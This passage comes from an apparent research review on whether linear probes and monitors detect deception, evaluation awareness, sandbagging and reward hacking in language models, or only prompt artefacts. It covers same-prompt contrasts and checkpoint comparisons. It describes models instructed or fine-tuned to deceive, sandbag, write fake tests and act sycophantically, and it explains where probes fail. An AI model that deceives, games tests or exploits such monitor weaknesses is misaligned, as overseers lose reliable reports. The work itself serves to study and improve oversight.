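Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all these experiments. This is expected, because the planted words were random and did not help to predict the labels. In a prompt confound the wording does help to predict the labels, so training on them favours a probe that uses the wording. The experiments therefore show that a trivial detail of the prompt can be the most prominent thing in the activations, but they do not show that supervised probes use such details. *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation* still lists prominent features unrelated to truth among the main difficulties for methods without labels.

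### Benchmark format and evaluation context

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, provides a supervised example. Researchers often look for this ability by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from messages that people sent to a chatbot. But benchmark questions also have a rigid layout, for example with four lettered options, which chat messages usually lack.

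*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) uses a 2×2 design on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate a prompt's context (test or ordinary use) from its format (benchmark-style or free-form). Ordinary training data contain only two of the four combinations, so Devbunova constructed the other two. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote chat messages as exam questions to produce ordinary requests in benchmark format. The free-form evaluation prompts are the opening lines of conversations in MuTual, a dialogue benchmark.

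The probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt. The table shows the share of prompts that the probes classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Trained on the usual two groups | Trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from three benchmarks | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Evaluation | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
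| Chat messages | Ordinary use | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as exam questions | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting the chat messages as exam questions raised the share from 0% to 94.5%. Length is unlikely to explain this, because Devbunova selected chat messages to match the length distribution of the benchmark questions before training. Before this matching, the median length was 248 characters for the benchmark questions and 113 for the chat messages. Formal language does not explain it either, because rewriting the messages in an academic tone without changing the layout left the share at about 0%. The other layers she reports showed the same pattern.

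It is less clear that the probe was wrong about the rewritten messages, because a multiple-choice question with four options looks like a test and nothing in the text shows that it started as a chat message. But a probe that relies on layout would miss an evaluation written to look like ordinary chat, and developers most need to know whether the model recognises evaluations of that kind.

There is weaker evidence that training the probe on all four groups fixed the problem. All the free-form evaluation prompts came from MuTual, which Devbunova calls a proxy, and the first line of a conversation may contain no sign of a test. The probe could have reached 100% by learning to recognise MuTual, since its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts. Testing it on free-form evaluation prompts from another source would help to show whether it did.

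The study involves no reinforcement training and no model responses, so it provides no direct evidence about reward hacking. The same design can be used to study hacking, by including clean responses to prompts that mention the loophole and hacked responses to prompts that do not.

### Removing the text that gives the behaviour away

Another way to measure how much a probe depends on text is to remove the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tests probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) after filtering out tokens that reveal the behaviour, such as a system message that asks for it or reasoning in which the model describes what it is doing. AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

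The paper notes that this kind of filtering is already standard when researchers evaluate monitors that see only a model's output. Without it, a monitor can get credit for finding an instruction that anyone could find by reading the prompt. The loss also depends on how the filtering works. If it removes only the activations at the revealing tokens, later tokens can still contain information that attention brought forward from them, and the measured loss will be too small. Removing the text before the model processes it avoids this but may change the model's behaviour.

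The same paper also reports results for models trained to show a behaviour without ever putting it into words. On these models the probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluations. For sandbagging they scored 0.51, which is barely better than guessing, compared with 0.89.

These models are closer to a reinforcement-trained reward hacker than the others in this section, because their behaviour comes from training and the text does not reveal it. The comparison is imperfectly controlled, since the specially trained models may differ from the original ones in more than what they write. Reward hacking in code is also often visible in the response. A fake test function, for example, may give a probe textual evidence of the behaviour even if the prompt gives none.

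### When the model is told to lie but tells the truth

A probe that detects lying should respond differently when a model ignores an instruction to lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) includes such cases for four instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system message asking for an honest answer and once with a system message asking for a deliberately false one. At every model size, a logistic-regression probe on the last token of the response separated the two sets of answers with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

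The models often failed to lie. When the 4B model had to give a false answer about which mammal builds a lodge, it praised the beaver's elaborate lodges. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive responses still contained the correct answer. A detector of false statements should have trouble separating these from the honest responses. The probe had no such trouble:

| Model | AUROC when the model lied | AUROC when it gave the correct answer anyway |
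|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Kumar concludes that the probe detects the "deceptive prompt regime", the internal state of a model given a deceptive instruction, rather than whether the model carries out the deception.

The experiment shows that the deceptive instruction is enough for a near-perfect score, but not that the probe has no information about whether the model lied. Both columns compare responses under the deceptive instruction with honest ones, and neither compares lies with failed lies. If a probe scored failed lies much higher than honest answers, and actual lies higher still, both columns would be close to 1. Comparing lies with failed lies under the deceptive prompt would show whether the probe's scores separate them.

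The sorting into lies and failed lies was also rough, because it only checked whether the response contained the expected string. One response that correctly named World War II counted as a lie because the answer key had "WWII". Such errors cannot explain the high scores for failed lies, but they would make a direct comparison of the two groups less reliable.

Other results in the paper suggest that the probes detected the prompt. The probes already scored above 0.98 in the first fifth of the layers, and when choosing a layer, Kumar excluded the first 30% to reduce the influence of the system message. A classifier based only on word frequencies scored between 0.48 and 0.56. The gap between this classifier and the probe grew with model size, which Kumar interprets as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways less visible in the text. But the classifier's input evidently excluded the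 system messages, which would have revealed the labels, while the probe could get information about them through attention. A probe that detected only the instruction would produce a similar gap.

### Changing the style of the answer

Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, including as a pirate, a small child and a robot. The system message was "Answer honestly" or "Deliberately give a false answer", followed by the style. Probes trained on unstyled answers lost much of their accuracy on the styled ones. Their average AUROC over the eight styles was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B.

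Kumar added four of the styles to the training set and tested the probes on the other four to see whether more varied training data would help. The average AUROC for the new styles rose from 0.916 to 0.979 on the 4B model and from 0.921 to 0.983 on the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the probes were fragile because their training data were too narrow.

In the repair experiment at 27B, which used layer 34, varied training raised the probe's average on the new styles by about 0.06, from about 0.92 without any styled training data to 0.983. Describing the repair as a rise from 0.485 would be misleading because that figure comes from layer 27, and most of the apparent recovery came with the change of layer.

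Varying the style stops the probe from relying on style, but the repaired probe could still be relying on the instruction rather than detecting deception. Every style, in training and in testing, kept the same contrast between an instruction to be honest and an instruction to give a false answer. Kumar also raises this possibility and thinks it is the more likely one, because lies and failed lies receive near-identical scores.

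The probes transferred poorly between datasets. At 27B, the probe trained on factual questions scored 0.460 on role-play deception. It scored 0.147 on examples from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model's answers contradict what it believes, so it usually ranked the honest examples above the deceptive ones. Retraining at a layer that suited the target dataset did not help on average. We would expect these results if each probe had learned the contrast in its own prompts, but also if role-play and sycophantic answers involve different internal states. The transfer scores can't distinguish between these two explanations.

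### The wording of the instruction pair

Probes trained on pairs of system messages also depend on the exact instructions in the messages. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of pair accounted for about 70% of the variation in performance between probes. To examine what probes trained on different pairs detect, they used Gemma 2 9B and built one pair for each of 16 kinds of deception, such as white lies, concealment and bluffing, then tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

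The default pair, which tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had an average AUROC of 0.689. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On the part of MASK about well-known facts, the score rose from 0.374 with the default pair to 0.697 with a pair about giving convenient but inaccurate answers. On sandbagging, where pairs about concealment did well, it rose from 0.518 to 0.657.

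Some of this gain comes from picking the best probe after seeing the results, since the best of 16 will usually beat the default even if the differences are noise. To check for this, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on one half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a dataset for each kind of deception, and the matching probe ranked in the top three on 8 of the 16. So the wording affects what a probe detects, though not in every case. Probes for several kinds of deception, including evasion and exaggeration, gave highly correlated scores, which suggests that their pairs share a large component.

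In one of their examples, the system message tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even if this means leaving things out. An airline executive then asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the default probe flags the answer as deceptive. A probe built from instructions to state the truth or its opposite classifies the answer correctly.

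A probe that responded to the instruction to protect Boeing would make this mistake. Natarajan and colleagues similarly suggest that the default probe may give a high score to a truthful answer when the role calls for a lie. Responding to the instruction would also help to explain the score of 0.374 on known facts. MASK puts the model under pressure to lie, and the label depends on whether the model gives in, so a probe that detects only the pressure is of little use. These are explanations after the fact, and the Boeing case is a single example.

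Kumar's failed lies also fit Natarajan and colleagues' view that the probes capture an intention to deceive, since a model could intend to deceive and then give the right answer by mistake. But neither study has examples where the model intends to deceive without a prompt that asks or presses it to. Such examples could help show whether the probes detect the intention or the prompt.

### How far this carries over to reward hacking

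The deception and evaluation studies show that supervised probes can reach near-perfect scores by using the prompt, in models from 4 to 27 billion parameters. None of them shows how large this confound is for a model that learned to hack through reinforcement training. The instructed-deception studies are probably close to a worst case, because every positive example has one kind of instruction and every negative example has another. But hacked and clean rollouts from a single training environment usually have the same system message, and their prompts differ mainly in the problem to be solved.

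Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems from Qwen3-8B as released, before any reinforcement training of their own, so their training had not taught the hacking in these data. The system message told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". In a version with tests that the model could not edit, it was also told that recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs would count as success. An earlier version without this permission produced no cheating in 160 attempts.

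Hacked and clean attempts had the same system message, so it could not reveal the label, but the problem could. In the test set with editable tests, 333 attempts successfully exploited the grader. They came from only 20 problems, and three of those problems supplied 80% of them. A detector could do well on pooled data partly by recognising the three problems. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared hacked and clean attempts at the same problem and averaged the results over problems. For detectors trained to find successful hacks, the two AUROCs were:

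| What the detector uses | Problems pooled | Within one problem |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the final code, read by the language model CodeBERT | 0.929 | 0.737 |
| 22 simple features of the final code and tests | 0.959 | 0.833 |
| Activations on an added question about whether the response was truthful | 0.976 | 0.882 |
| Activations from writing the code, eight highest-scoring tokens | 0.996 | 0.968 |
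| Activations from writing the code, averages and last tokens | 0.989 | 0.987 |

Six of the seven detectors scored lower within a problem than on pooled data. The exception was a word-frequency classifier, which scored 0.789 within a problem and 0.771 on pooled data. The drop was large for CodeBERT but small for the probes on activations from when the model wrote the code, so the identity of the problem can inflate a score without accounting for most of it.

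The detector's ability to recognise problems may not explain the whole drop from the pooled score to the within-problem average. The pooled score depends mostly on the three problems with the most hacks, while the within-problem average weights all 20 equally. If a detector worked best on those three, its pooled score would be higher than its within-problem average even if it never used the problem's identity.

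The difference nearly disappeared when the positive examples were spread across more problems. Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors to find any attempted shortcut, successful or not. There were 2,478 attempts across 155 problems, and the pooled and within-problem scores of the activation-based detectors differed by at most 0.012. The risk from problem identity therefore depends on how concentrated the hacks are. It is probably greatest early in training, when a model hacks only a few problems and a developer would most like a warning.

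### When it is useful to detect the instruction

A probe that detects a deceptive instruction can still be useful. Kumar suggests using such probes as intent monitors, which would warn that a model is operating under deceptive instructions even if its latest answer is correct. An operator may want that warning before the model says something false. The instruction may also be hard to find by reading, since it could be in a long retrieved document or phrased in a way that a keyword filter would miss. A probe might still respond to the instruction's effect on the model's internal state.

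An operator who can read the whole prompt, however, could instead ask another language model whether the prompt contains a deceptive instruction. A probe takes less compute, because the activations already exist, but the studies above do not show that it is more accurate. A probe that detects the instruction would also be a poor guide to individual answers. In Kumar's data, a perfect detector of the deceptive instruction would flag every response given under it, including the 29% to 41% that contained the right answer.

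A probe that detects the instruction cannot show what reinforcement training taught a model. Khalifa and colleagues trained models with inoculation prompts, using a training prompt that ended with the sentence "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly". The models hacked almost always with the inoculation text and almost never without it, so a probe that detected this sentence would predict their hacking almost perfectly. But the sentence was in the prompt from the first training step, so the same probe could give the same score to a checkpoint that had not yet learned to hack.

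The LeetCode environment contains no instruction to hack, so a detector of deceptive instructions would have nothing to respond to, whether or not the model had learned to hack.

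## How does a same-prompt contrast work, and what does it leave in?

A same-prompt contrast compares hacked and clean responses to the same prompt, including the same system message. GRPO already samples many responses to each prompt, so a training run produces this data with little extra work whenever the responses to a prompt include both kinds.

### The procedure

1. Take one checkpoint and sample several rollouts for each prompt, for example 16.
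2. Label each rollout as hacked or clean, for example by running the code.
3. Keep the mixed groups and drop the rest.
4. Run the remaining rollouts through the same checkpoint and record one activation for each, such as the average over the response tokens at one layer.
5. Within each group, subtract the average clean activation from the average hacked one.
6. Average these differences over the groups.

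If $H_j$ and $C_j$ are the hacked and clean rollouts for prompt $j$, and $M$ is the number of mixed groups, then

$$d_j = \frac{1}{|H_j|}\sum_{i \in H_j} h_{ij} - \frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{i \in C_j} h_{ij}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} d_j.$$

An easy way to check that the prompts match is to look at the difference at the last prompt token, which should be zero apart from rounding. If it isn't, the prompts differ somewhere, perhaps in the system message or the formatting around it.

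Some groups give a more precise difference than others. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, the noise in $d_j$ has standard deviation $0.5\sigma$ for a group with eight hacked and eight clean rollouts, but $1.03\sigma$ for a group with one hacked and fifteen clean rollouts. Weighting each group by $|H_j||C_j|/(|H_j|+|C_j|)$ gives the least noisy average, and is equivalent to regressing the activations on the label with a separate intercept for each prompt. Equal weights give a noisier average, but they stop the evenly split groups from dominating it.

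### What cancels and what does not

In the additive model, each prompt shifts the activation by its own vector. Write $u_j$ for the shift from prompt $j$, so that

$$h_{ij} = c + b_{ij}\,v + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Every rollout in the group contains $c + u_j$ in full, so both averages do too, and subtracting one from the other leaves $d_j$ equal to $v$ plus noise. This works however long $u_j$ is and whether or not it overlaps with $v$, and the researcher doesn't need to know how the prompts differ.

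The subtraction does not remove an interaction between hacking and the prompt. Suppose that hacking adds $v + w_j$ on prompt $j$, where $w_j$ is the part specific to that prompt. The clean rollouts do not contain $w_j$, so subtracting them leaves $d_j = v + w_j$ plus noise, and $d$ contains the average of the $w_j$ over the mixed groups.

If the $w_j$ point in unrelated directions, averaging removes most of their effect on $d$. With each $w_j$ as long as $v$ and at right angles to it, the average of the $w_j$ over 25 groups is a fifth of that length, and $d$ has a cosine of 0.98 with $v$. A pattern shared by many prompts does not average out. Suppose hacking adds $v + w$ on hard problems and $v - w$ on easy ones, with $w$ half as long as $v$ and at right angles to it. If 80% of the mixed groups come from hard problems, $d$ settles at $v + 0.6w$, and adding more groups does not remove the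 $0.6w$. The cosine is still 0.96, but a larger $w$ would lower it.

Interactions occur in real models. When Farquhar and colleagues put the same word at the end of both halves of a pair, subtracting one half from the other did not remove the word's effect.

### How many mixed groups there are

If the model hacks with probability $q$, independently in each of $G$ rollouts, then all of them hack with probability $q^G$ and none with probability $(1-q)^G$. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

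$$1 - q^G - (1-q)^G.$$

The same formula appears in work on the efficiency of GRPO, with $q$ as the chance of a correct answer, because a group with equal rewards gives no training signal. *Where Groups Split* (2026) calculates that when $q$ is 5%, about 66% of groups of eight have equal rewards. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) finds that at least half of groups of eight contain both correct and incorrect answers when $q$ is between about 8% and 92%. For groups of 16, the range widens to about 4% to 96%.

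| Hack rate | Mixed, groups of 8 | Mixed, groups of 16 | Mixed groups per step (16 prompts, 16 rollouts each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2 |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% | 2.4 |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% | 9.0 |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | 13.0 |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% | 16.0 |

The first row is Qwen3-4B's starting hack rate in the LeetCode environment. A hack rate of 99% late in training gives as few mixed groups as a rate of 1%, because clean responses are then rare.

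Larger groups barely help when hacks are rare and the total number of rollouts is fixed. At a rate of 1%, 256 rollouts contain 2.6 hacks on average. Dividing them into 32 groups of 8 gives 2.5 mixed groups, and 16 groups of 16 give 2.4, since most mixed groups contain a single hack. Collecting 100 mixed groups at this rate takes nearly 11,000 rollouts, or 42 training steps. The model would change over those steps, so it is better to sample all the rollouts from one saved checkpoint.

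The share of mixed groups also depends on what counts as a hack. If only outright hacks count (79% of the trained LeetCode models' responses), the formula gives 98% of groups of 16 as mixed. If correct solutions that still replace the test function also count (another 14% of responses), the share falls to 69%.

Some training methods discard groups that would be useful for a same-prompt contrast. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples extra groups and discards those in which every reward is the same. In the LeetCode environment, DAPO would discard a group of eight honest solutions and eight successful hacks, which is close to ideal for the contrast.

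### Unequal hack rates and the selection they cause

The table assumes that every prompt has the same hack rate. If the rates vary around the same average, there are fewer mixed groups, because the formula is concave in $q$. In the extreme case, a model that always hacks on 10% of its prompts and never on the others has an average rate of 10% and no mixed groups.

Shortcut rates varied widely between problems in Jiang and colleagues' data, which came from Qwen3-8B under system messages that encouraged hacking. In the test set with editable tests, the model tried a shortcut in 16% of its attempts, with 80 attempts per problem on average. If the rate had been the same for every problem, practically all of them would have had both kinds of attempt, with and without a shortcut, but 35 of the 190 problems had no shortcut at all. With read-only tests, the model made about 200 attempts per problem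 and tried a shortcut in 22% of them, yet only 84 of the 125 problems had both kinds.

Unequal rates also affect which prompts the direction describes. Suppose that a third of the prompts have a hack rate of 1%, a third 50% and a third 99%. With 16 rollouts each, the middle third supplies 77% of the mixed groups. Prompts on which the model always hacks supply none, though a developer may care about those the most. This selection is harmless if hacking adds the same vector on every prompt. If the vector varies with the prompt, $d$ describes hacking on prompts where the model sometimes hacks and sometimes doesn't, and it may be a poor guide to hacking on prompts where the model always or almost always hacks.

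### Where the responses come from

Rollouts sampled from the model under one prompt are the cleanest source, but the model must already hack some of the time. If it doesn't, researchers can take one problem and write a solution that hacks and one that doesn't, or have another model write them. A careful writer can also match the two solutions for length and style, which sampling does not guarantee.

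*HARVE* (2026) uses ready-made pairs to study reward models, which score responses instead of writing them. Each pair has a good response and a hacked response to the same prompt, and the paper keeps only the pairs where the reward model scored the hacked one higher. For each type of hack, it then averages the shift in the final hidden state $h$ from the good response to the hacked one. Because the reward is $w \cdot h$ for a fixed vector $w$, this selection guarantees that every shift, and therefore the average, has a positive component along $w$. The selection suits the paper's aim of making the reward less sensitive to hacks that work. A direction for hacked text in general would also need the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly.

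Handwritten pairs show how a model represents a hack it reads, which may differ from its internal state when it produces one. Kirch and colleagues (2025) address this in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*. Jiang and colleagues cite that paper as raising questions about whether probes trained on such data generalise as the agent changes.

Jiang and colleagues' own data provide a milder test, using text from the same model under a different prompt. They removed the sentences that permitted shortcuts from the read-only system message and collected 4,000 new attempts, of which only 37 were shortcuts. The detectors trained under the old message still ranked shortcuts above honest attempts at the same problem, with AUROCs of 0.98 or higher for the activation-based ones. This result is encouraging, but the shortcuts came from only ten problems and the model's weights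 had not changed.

A third option is to ask for the behaviour in the system message and then remove the message. The model writes hacked responses under one message and clean responses under another. The researcher then puts both sets of responses after the same neutral prompt and recomputes the activations. Recomputing is essential because the original activations contain information from the instruction. The prompts now match, but the instruction may have left traces in the responses.

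*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) had this problem in its training data for two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. A system prompt told each model to answer deceptively on mathematics problems about harmful topics, such as smuggling contraband through an airport. The training examples left out the system prompt, but the models' written reasoning often cited it as the reason for deceiving. Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote those passages so that the models seemed to have chosen deception themselves. A probe run on activations from the unedited responses could have detected the instruction in their text.

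Even after the rewriting, the reasoning still described the behaviour openly, in one example as "deliberate obfuscation through calculated errors". Fine-tuning on about 100 such examples, together with about 900 correct solutions to ordinary problems, taught the models to deceive without being instructed to. The researchers then applied a probe trained on the usual honest and dishonest instructions. On QwQ-32B, it separated deceptive from honest answers even without a system prompt, which is evidence that such probes can detect more than the instruction.

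The probe failed on Qwen3-32B, which sometimes planned a false answer in its reasoning but then gave the correct one. The probe still registered deception in those cases. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* attributes the failure to a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. The results on both models are also consistent with the probe responding to the written plan. A researcher who removes the system message therefore has to check the response for text that gives the probe the same cue.

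### A worked case: correctness in Countdown

In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used same-prompt comparisons to study correctness rather than hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, an arithmetic game with a target number, using RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. They then used a logistic regression probe to predict whether the model's next answer would be correct from the activation at the end of its reasoning. They evaluated the probe on 406 problems not used in the reinforcement training, and always tested it on problems it had not seen.

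| | Before reinforcement training | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, problems pooled | 0.904 | 0.980 |
| AUROC within one problem, averaged | 0.882 | 0.927 |

Training raised the pooled score by 0.076 but the within-problem score by only 0.045, so some of the pooled gain may come from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the within-problem score leaves out problems that the model always or never solved. One control suggests that difficulty plays only a small part. A probe on random tokens from the reasoning scored only 0.562, even though those activations could also contain information about the problem.

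They also compared the probe's scores on matched correct and incorrect answers to the same prompt, and report a p-value below $10^{-7}$ from 218 to 244 pairs. They do not explain how they formed the pairs. A p-value that small makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the effect need not be large. With 230 pairs, a probe that ranked the correct answer higher only 70% of the time would pass a simple sign test at that level. The result also held in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

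All these tests use a probe trained on pooled data. They show that the probe detects something besides the prompt, but they do not remove any prompt component from the probe's direction. Removing it would require a same-prompt contrast in training as well as testing.

Another of their comparisons keeps even more constant by using two answers from the same response. In 490 rollouts, the 0.5B model first gave a correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. A probe at the start of each answer gave the first an average score of 0.856 and the second 0.154. When both answers were correct, the average fell only from 0.874 to 0.823, so the later position cannot explain the larger drop. The prompt cannot explain it either, because it is the same for both answers.

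Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's output as the reward instead of correctness, which revealed a confound unrelated to the prompt. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt. Any part of the probe's score that depends only on the prompt is the same for all of them and cancels, so the model could gain reward only by changing its responses. In the run that started from the model before reinforcement training, the probe's score rose to 0.99 while the share of correct final answers fell to 7.7%, compared with 60.7% for the model trained on correctness.

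The model had learned a style in which every response contained at least three of seven stock features, such as the phrase "step by step" or a numbered list. In the earlier model, which was trained on correctness, 15% of responses contained that many. The number of stock features in that model's responses correlated with correctness at 0.32, and Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the probe had picked up this association. A same-prompt contrast will not remove the association if it also holds among answers to the same problem. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest rewriting correct and incorrect solutions in matching neutral prose before training the probe, but have not tried it.

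### What remains confounded

A hacked response can differ from a clean one in many ways besides the hack itself. Jiang and colleagues measured how well some of these differences identify attempted shortcuts among responses to the same problem.

| What the detector uses | AUROC within one problem, editable tests | AUROC within one problem, read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the final turn | 0.216 | 0.577 |
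| Whether the code passed the visible tests | 0.427 | 0.742 |
| Whether the attempt edited the tests | 0.920 | 0.500 |
| 22 simple features of the final code and tests | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Activations, eight highest-scoring tokens | 0.981 | 0.997 |

Response length strongly predicts shortcuts when the tests are editable. An AUROC of 0.216 for length means that responses with shortcuts were usually shorter, so a detector that favoured short responses would score 0.784. Averaging activations over the response does not remove the effect of length, because tokens near the start make up a larger share of a short response.

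Comparing segments within one response does not solve this either, because the segments differ in position. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* found a direction along which activations moved as the model approached an action, whether it was about to make a hacking edit or honestly submit a failing solution. Subtracting the activations on earlier text from those on a hacking segment would leave some of that movement. Subtracting the activations on a segment in which the model decides against hacking should remove most of it.

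Tell-tale code is harder to deal with because it is partly the behaviour itself. The 22 simple features, which don't require access to the model's activations, beat the activation detector on editable tests and came close to it on read-only ones. A same-prompt direction could therefore represent little more than the presence of a weakened test or a hard-coded output. That may be enough for a monitor, but it would not show that the model represents its actions as cheating.

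Reading activations before the code is complete removes some of this evidence. After 10% of the final turn, the activation detector scored 0.887 on editable tests and 0.623 on read-only ones. However, the model had up to three turns, and its earlier code was still in the context, so the early score may partly reflect a shortcut the model had already taken. Because of that earlier code, two attempts at one problem have identical prompts only in the first turn. When Jiang and colleagues compared only attempts that ended on the same turn, the detector's overall score fell only from 0.987 to 0.984, but this comparison controls for the number of turns, not for what the model wrote in them.

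The choice of clean examples can make correctness a confound. If the hacked responses fail the real tests and most of the clean ones pass, the direction will partly separate wrong code from right code. The probe scores in Countdown suggest that even a very small model can represent this difference clearly. Comparing hacks with honest failures keeps correctness fixed, but the hacks pass the visible tests and the failures usually don't.

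The label can also conflate attempting a hack with succeeding at it. Jiang and colleagues trained one set of probes to detect any attempted shortcut and another to detect only successful ones, using the same number of positive examples from the same problems. When tested on all attempted shortcuts within a problem, the first set scored 0.941 and the second scored 0.435, which is worse than guessing. The second set still separated successful shortcuts from honest passes (0.851), but not failed shortcuts from honest failures (0.471). The prompts were equally well matched in both tests, so the difference came from the labels.

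Authorship is not a confound as long as the same checkpoint writes every response. If a researcher has too few groups with both hacks and clean responses, and adds a ready-made hack to each all-clean group, that hack will be the only response in its group that the model did not write. The direction could then represent unfamiliar text instead of hacking.

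## How can checkpoints be compared without mistaking new text for new representations?

A same-prompt contrast shows how hacked and clean responses differ inside one checkpoint, but not whether reinforcement training created the difference. The model may have represented fake test functions differently from real ones before it wrote any fake ones. To claim that training taught the model a hacking direction, researchers have to compare the model before and after training.

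The simplest comparison is to sample responses from both checkpoints, score each set with the same probe, and subtract. But the trained model writes different responses, and different words produce different activations in any model. The score can rise a lot even if training did not change how the model represents any given text.

### Splitting the change into two parts

Let $s(M, T)$ be the average probe score when model $M$ processes the responses $T$, each after its own prompt. Call the model before training $M_0$ and its responses $T_0$, and the model after training $M_1$ and its responses $T_1$, with the same prompts for both. Then

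$$s(M_1,T_1) - s(M_0,T_0) = \underbrace{s(M_0,T_1) - s(M_0,T_0)}_{\text{change of text}} + \underbrace{s(M_1,T_1) - s(M_0,T_1)}_{\text{change of representation}}.$$

The text part compares new responses with old ones inside the old model. The representation part, which Wong and colleagues call representation drift, compares the two models on the same new responses. Measuring this drift takes little compute, since it only requires saving the tokens of the trained model's responses and running them through the old model as well. The probe has to stay fixed throughout, since retraining it at each checkpoint would add a third source of change.

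In this example with invented numbers, the old model never hacks and the new one hacks in 80% of its responses. With the old model's activations, a clean response scores 1.0 and a hacked one scores 3.0. With the new model's activations, a clean response also scores 1.0, but a hacked one scores 3.5.

| | Old responses (no hacks) | New responses (80% hacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0 | 2.6 |
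| New model | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The score rises from 1.0 to 3.0. The change in text accounts for 1.6 of that rise, and the change in representation accounts for 0.4. A plot of the average score over training would climb steeply, but most of the climb would appear even if the old model had processed every response.

The split depends on which text we use to compare the models. The models differ only on hacked responses, and the old text has none, so on that text the representation part would be zero and the text part 2.0. It is better to report all four averages, or to score hacked and clean responses separately. In the example, the score for a hacked response rises by 0.5 and the score for a clean one does not change, whatever the hack rate.

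The same split applies to directions. If researchers average each model's activations on its own responses and subtract the old model's average from the new model's, the result reflects any differences between the two sets of text, including their length and layout.

*From Rebound to Remedy* tracked a "shortcut" direction while Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B trained on LeetCode problems. When the models could overwrite the tests, the average shortcut score rose along with the hack rate. When they could not, the score stayed flat. But the paper scored each checkpoint on its own new responses, and hacked responses scored higher than the others, so a growing share of hacks would raise the average even if nothing else changed. Directions extracted again from the trained checkpoints pointed in nearly the same direction as before, but this doesn't establish whether the same response scores higher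 after training. Running the late checkpoints' responses through the starting model and comparing the scores would test that.

Crossing models and text can also be informative when the outcome is accuracy. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) had one version of Olmo-3-7B start solutions to mathematics problems and another version finish them. Alone, the base model solved 41.7% of the problems and the reinforcement-trained model 75.1%. The base model solved 77.7% when it continued an opening from the trained model, while the trained model solved only 43.7% when it continued an opening from the base model. The switch came two tokens after the first blank line, where the trained model nearly always wrote "Okay,". By the arithmetic above, the new opening accounts for 36.0 points of the gain and the change of model for −2.6. A few words of text can therefore produce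 much of reinforcement training's effect on accuracy, although the experiment did not measure probe scores.

### When a judge and a probe disagree

A student project at Stanford in 2026 used the split to explain a puzzling result about sycophancy. The project trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on multiple-choice science questions in which the user always says they believe a wrong answer. One reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The other also subtracted a penalty of up to 1, based on another language model's rating of how much the response deferred to the user.

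The student then measured sycophancy in two ways on 200 new prompts: with the judge, on a scale from 0 to 100, and with the projection of the response's activations onto a persona vector for sycophancy at layer 20. The changes from the starting model were:

| Reward during training | Judge's score | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | −2.97 | −0.06 |
| Correctness minus the judge's penalty, first seed | −4.43 | +0.29 |
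| Correctness minus the judge's penalty, second seed | −7.48 | +0.22 |

With the penalty, the judge rated the responses as less sycophantic while the projection moved towards sycophancy. Something in the new responses raised the projection in both the original and trained models, so the split does not support the conclusion that the model had learned to sound independent while becoming more sycophantic internally. When the original model processed the first penalty run's responses, the projection was 0.32 higher than on its own responses. When the trained model processed the same responses, the projection was 0.29 above that baseline. The text part was therefore +0.32 and the representation part −0.03, which is within the noise.

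It remains unclear whether the judge's score or the persona vector measured the responses correctly. The judge's score was part of the reward, so its fall is weak evidence that the model became less sycophantic. The persona vector may partly represent the instructions that produced it. Adding the vector to the model's activations raised the judge's score from 4 to 90, so the direction can produce sycophantic text. But the movement along it was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, and could still have another cause. The effect grew in later layers, but the student reports the split only for layer 20 of the first penalty run.

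### Why identical text is not enough

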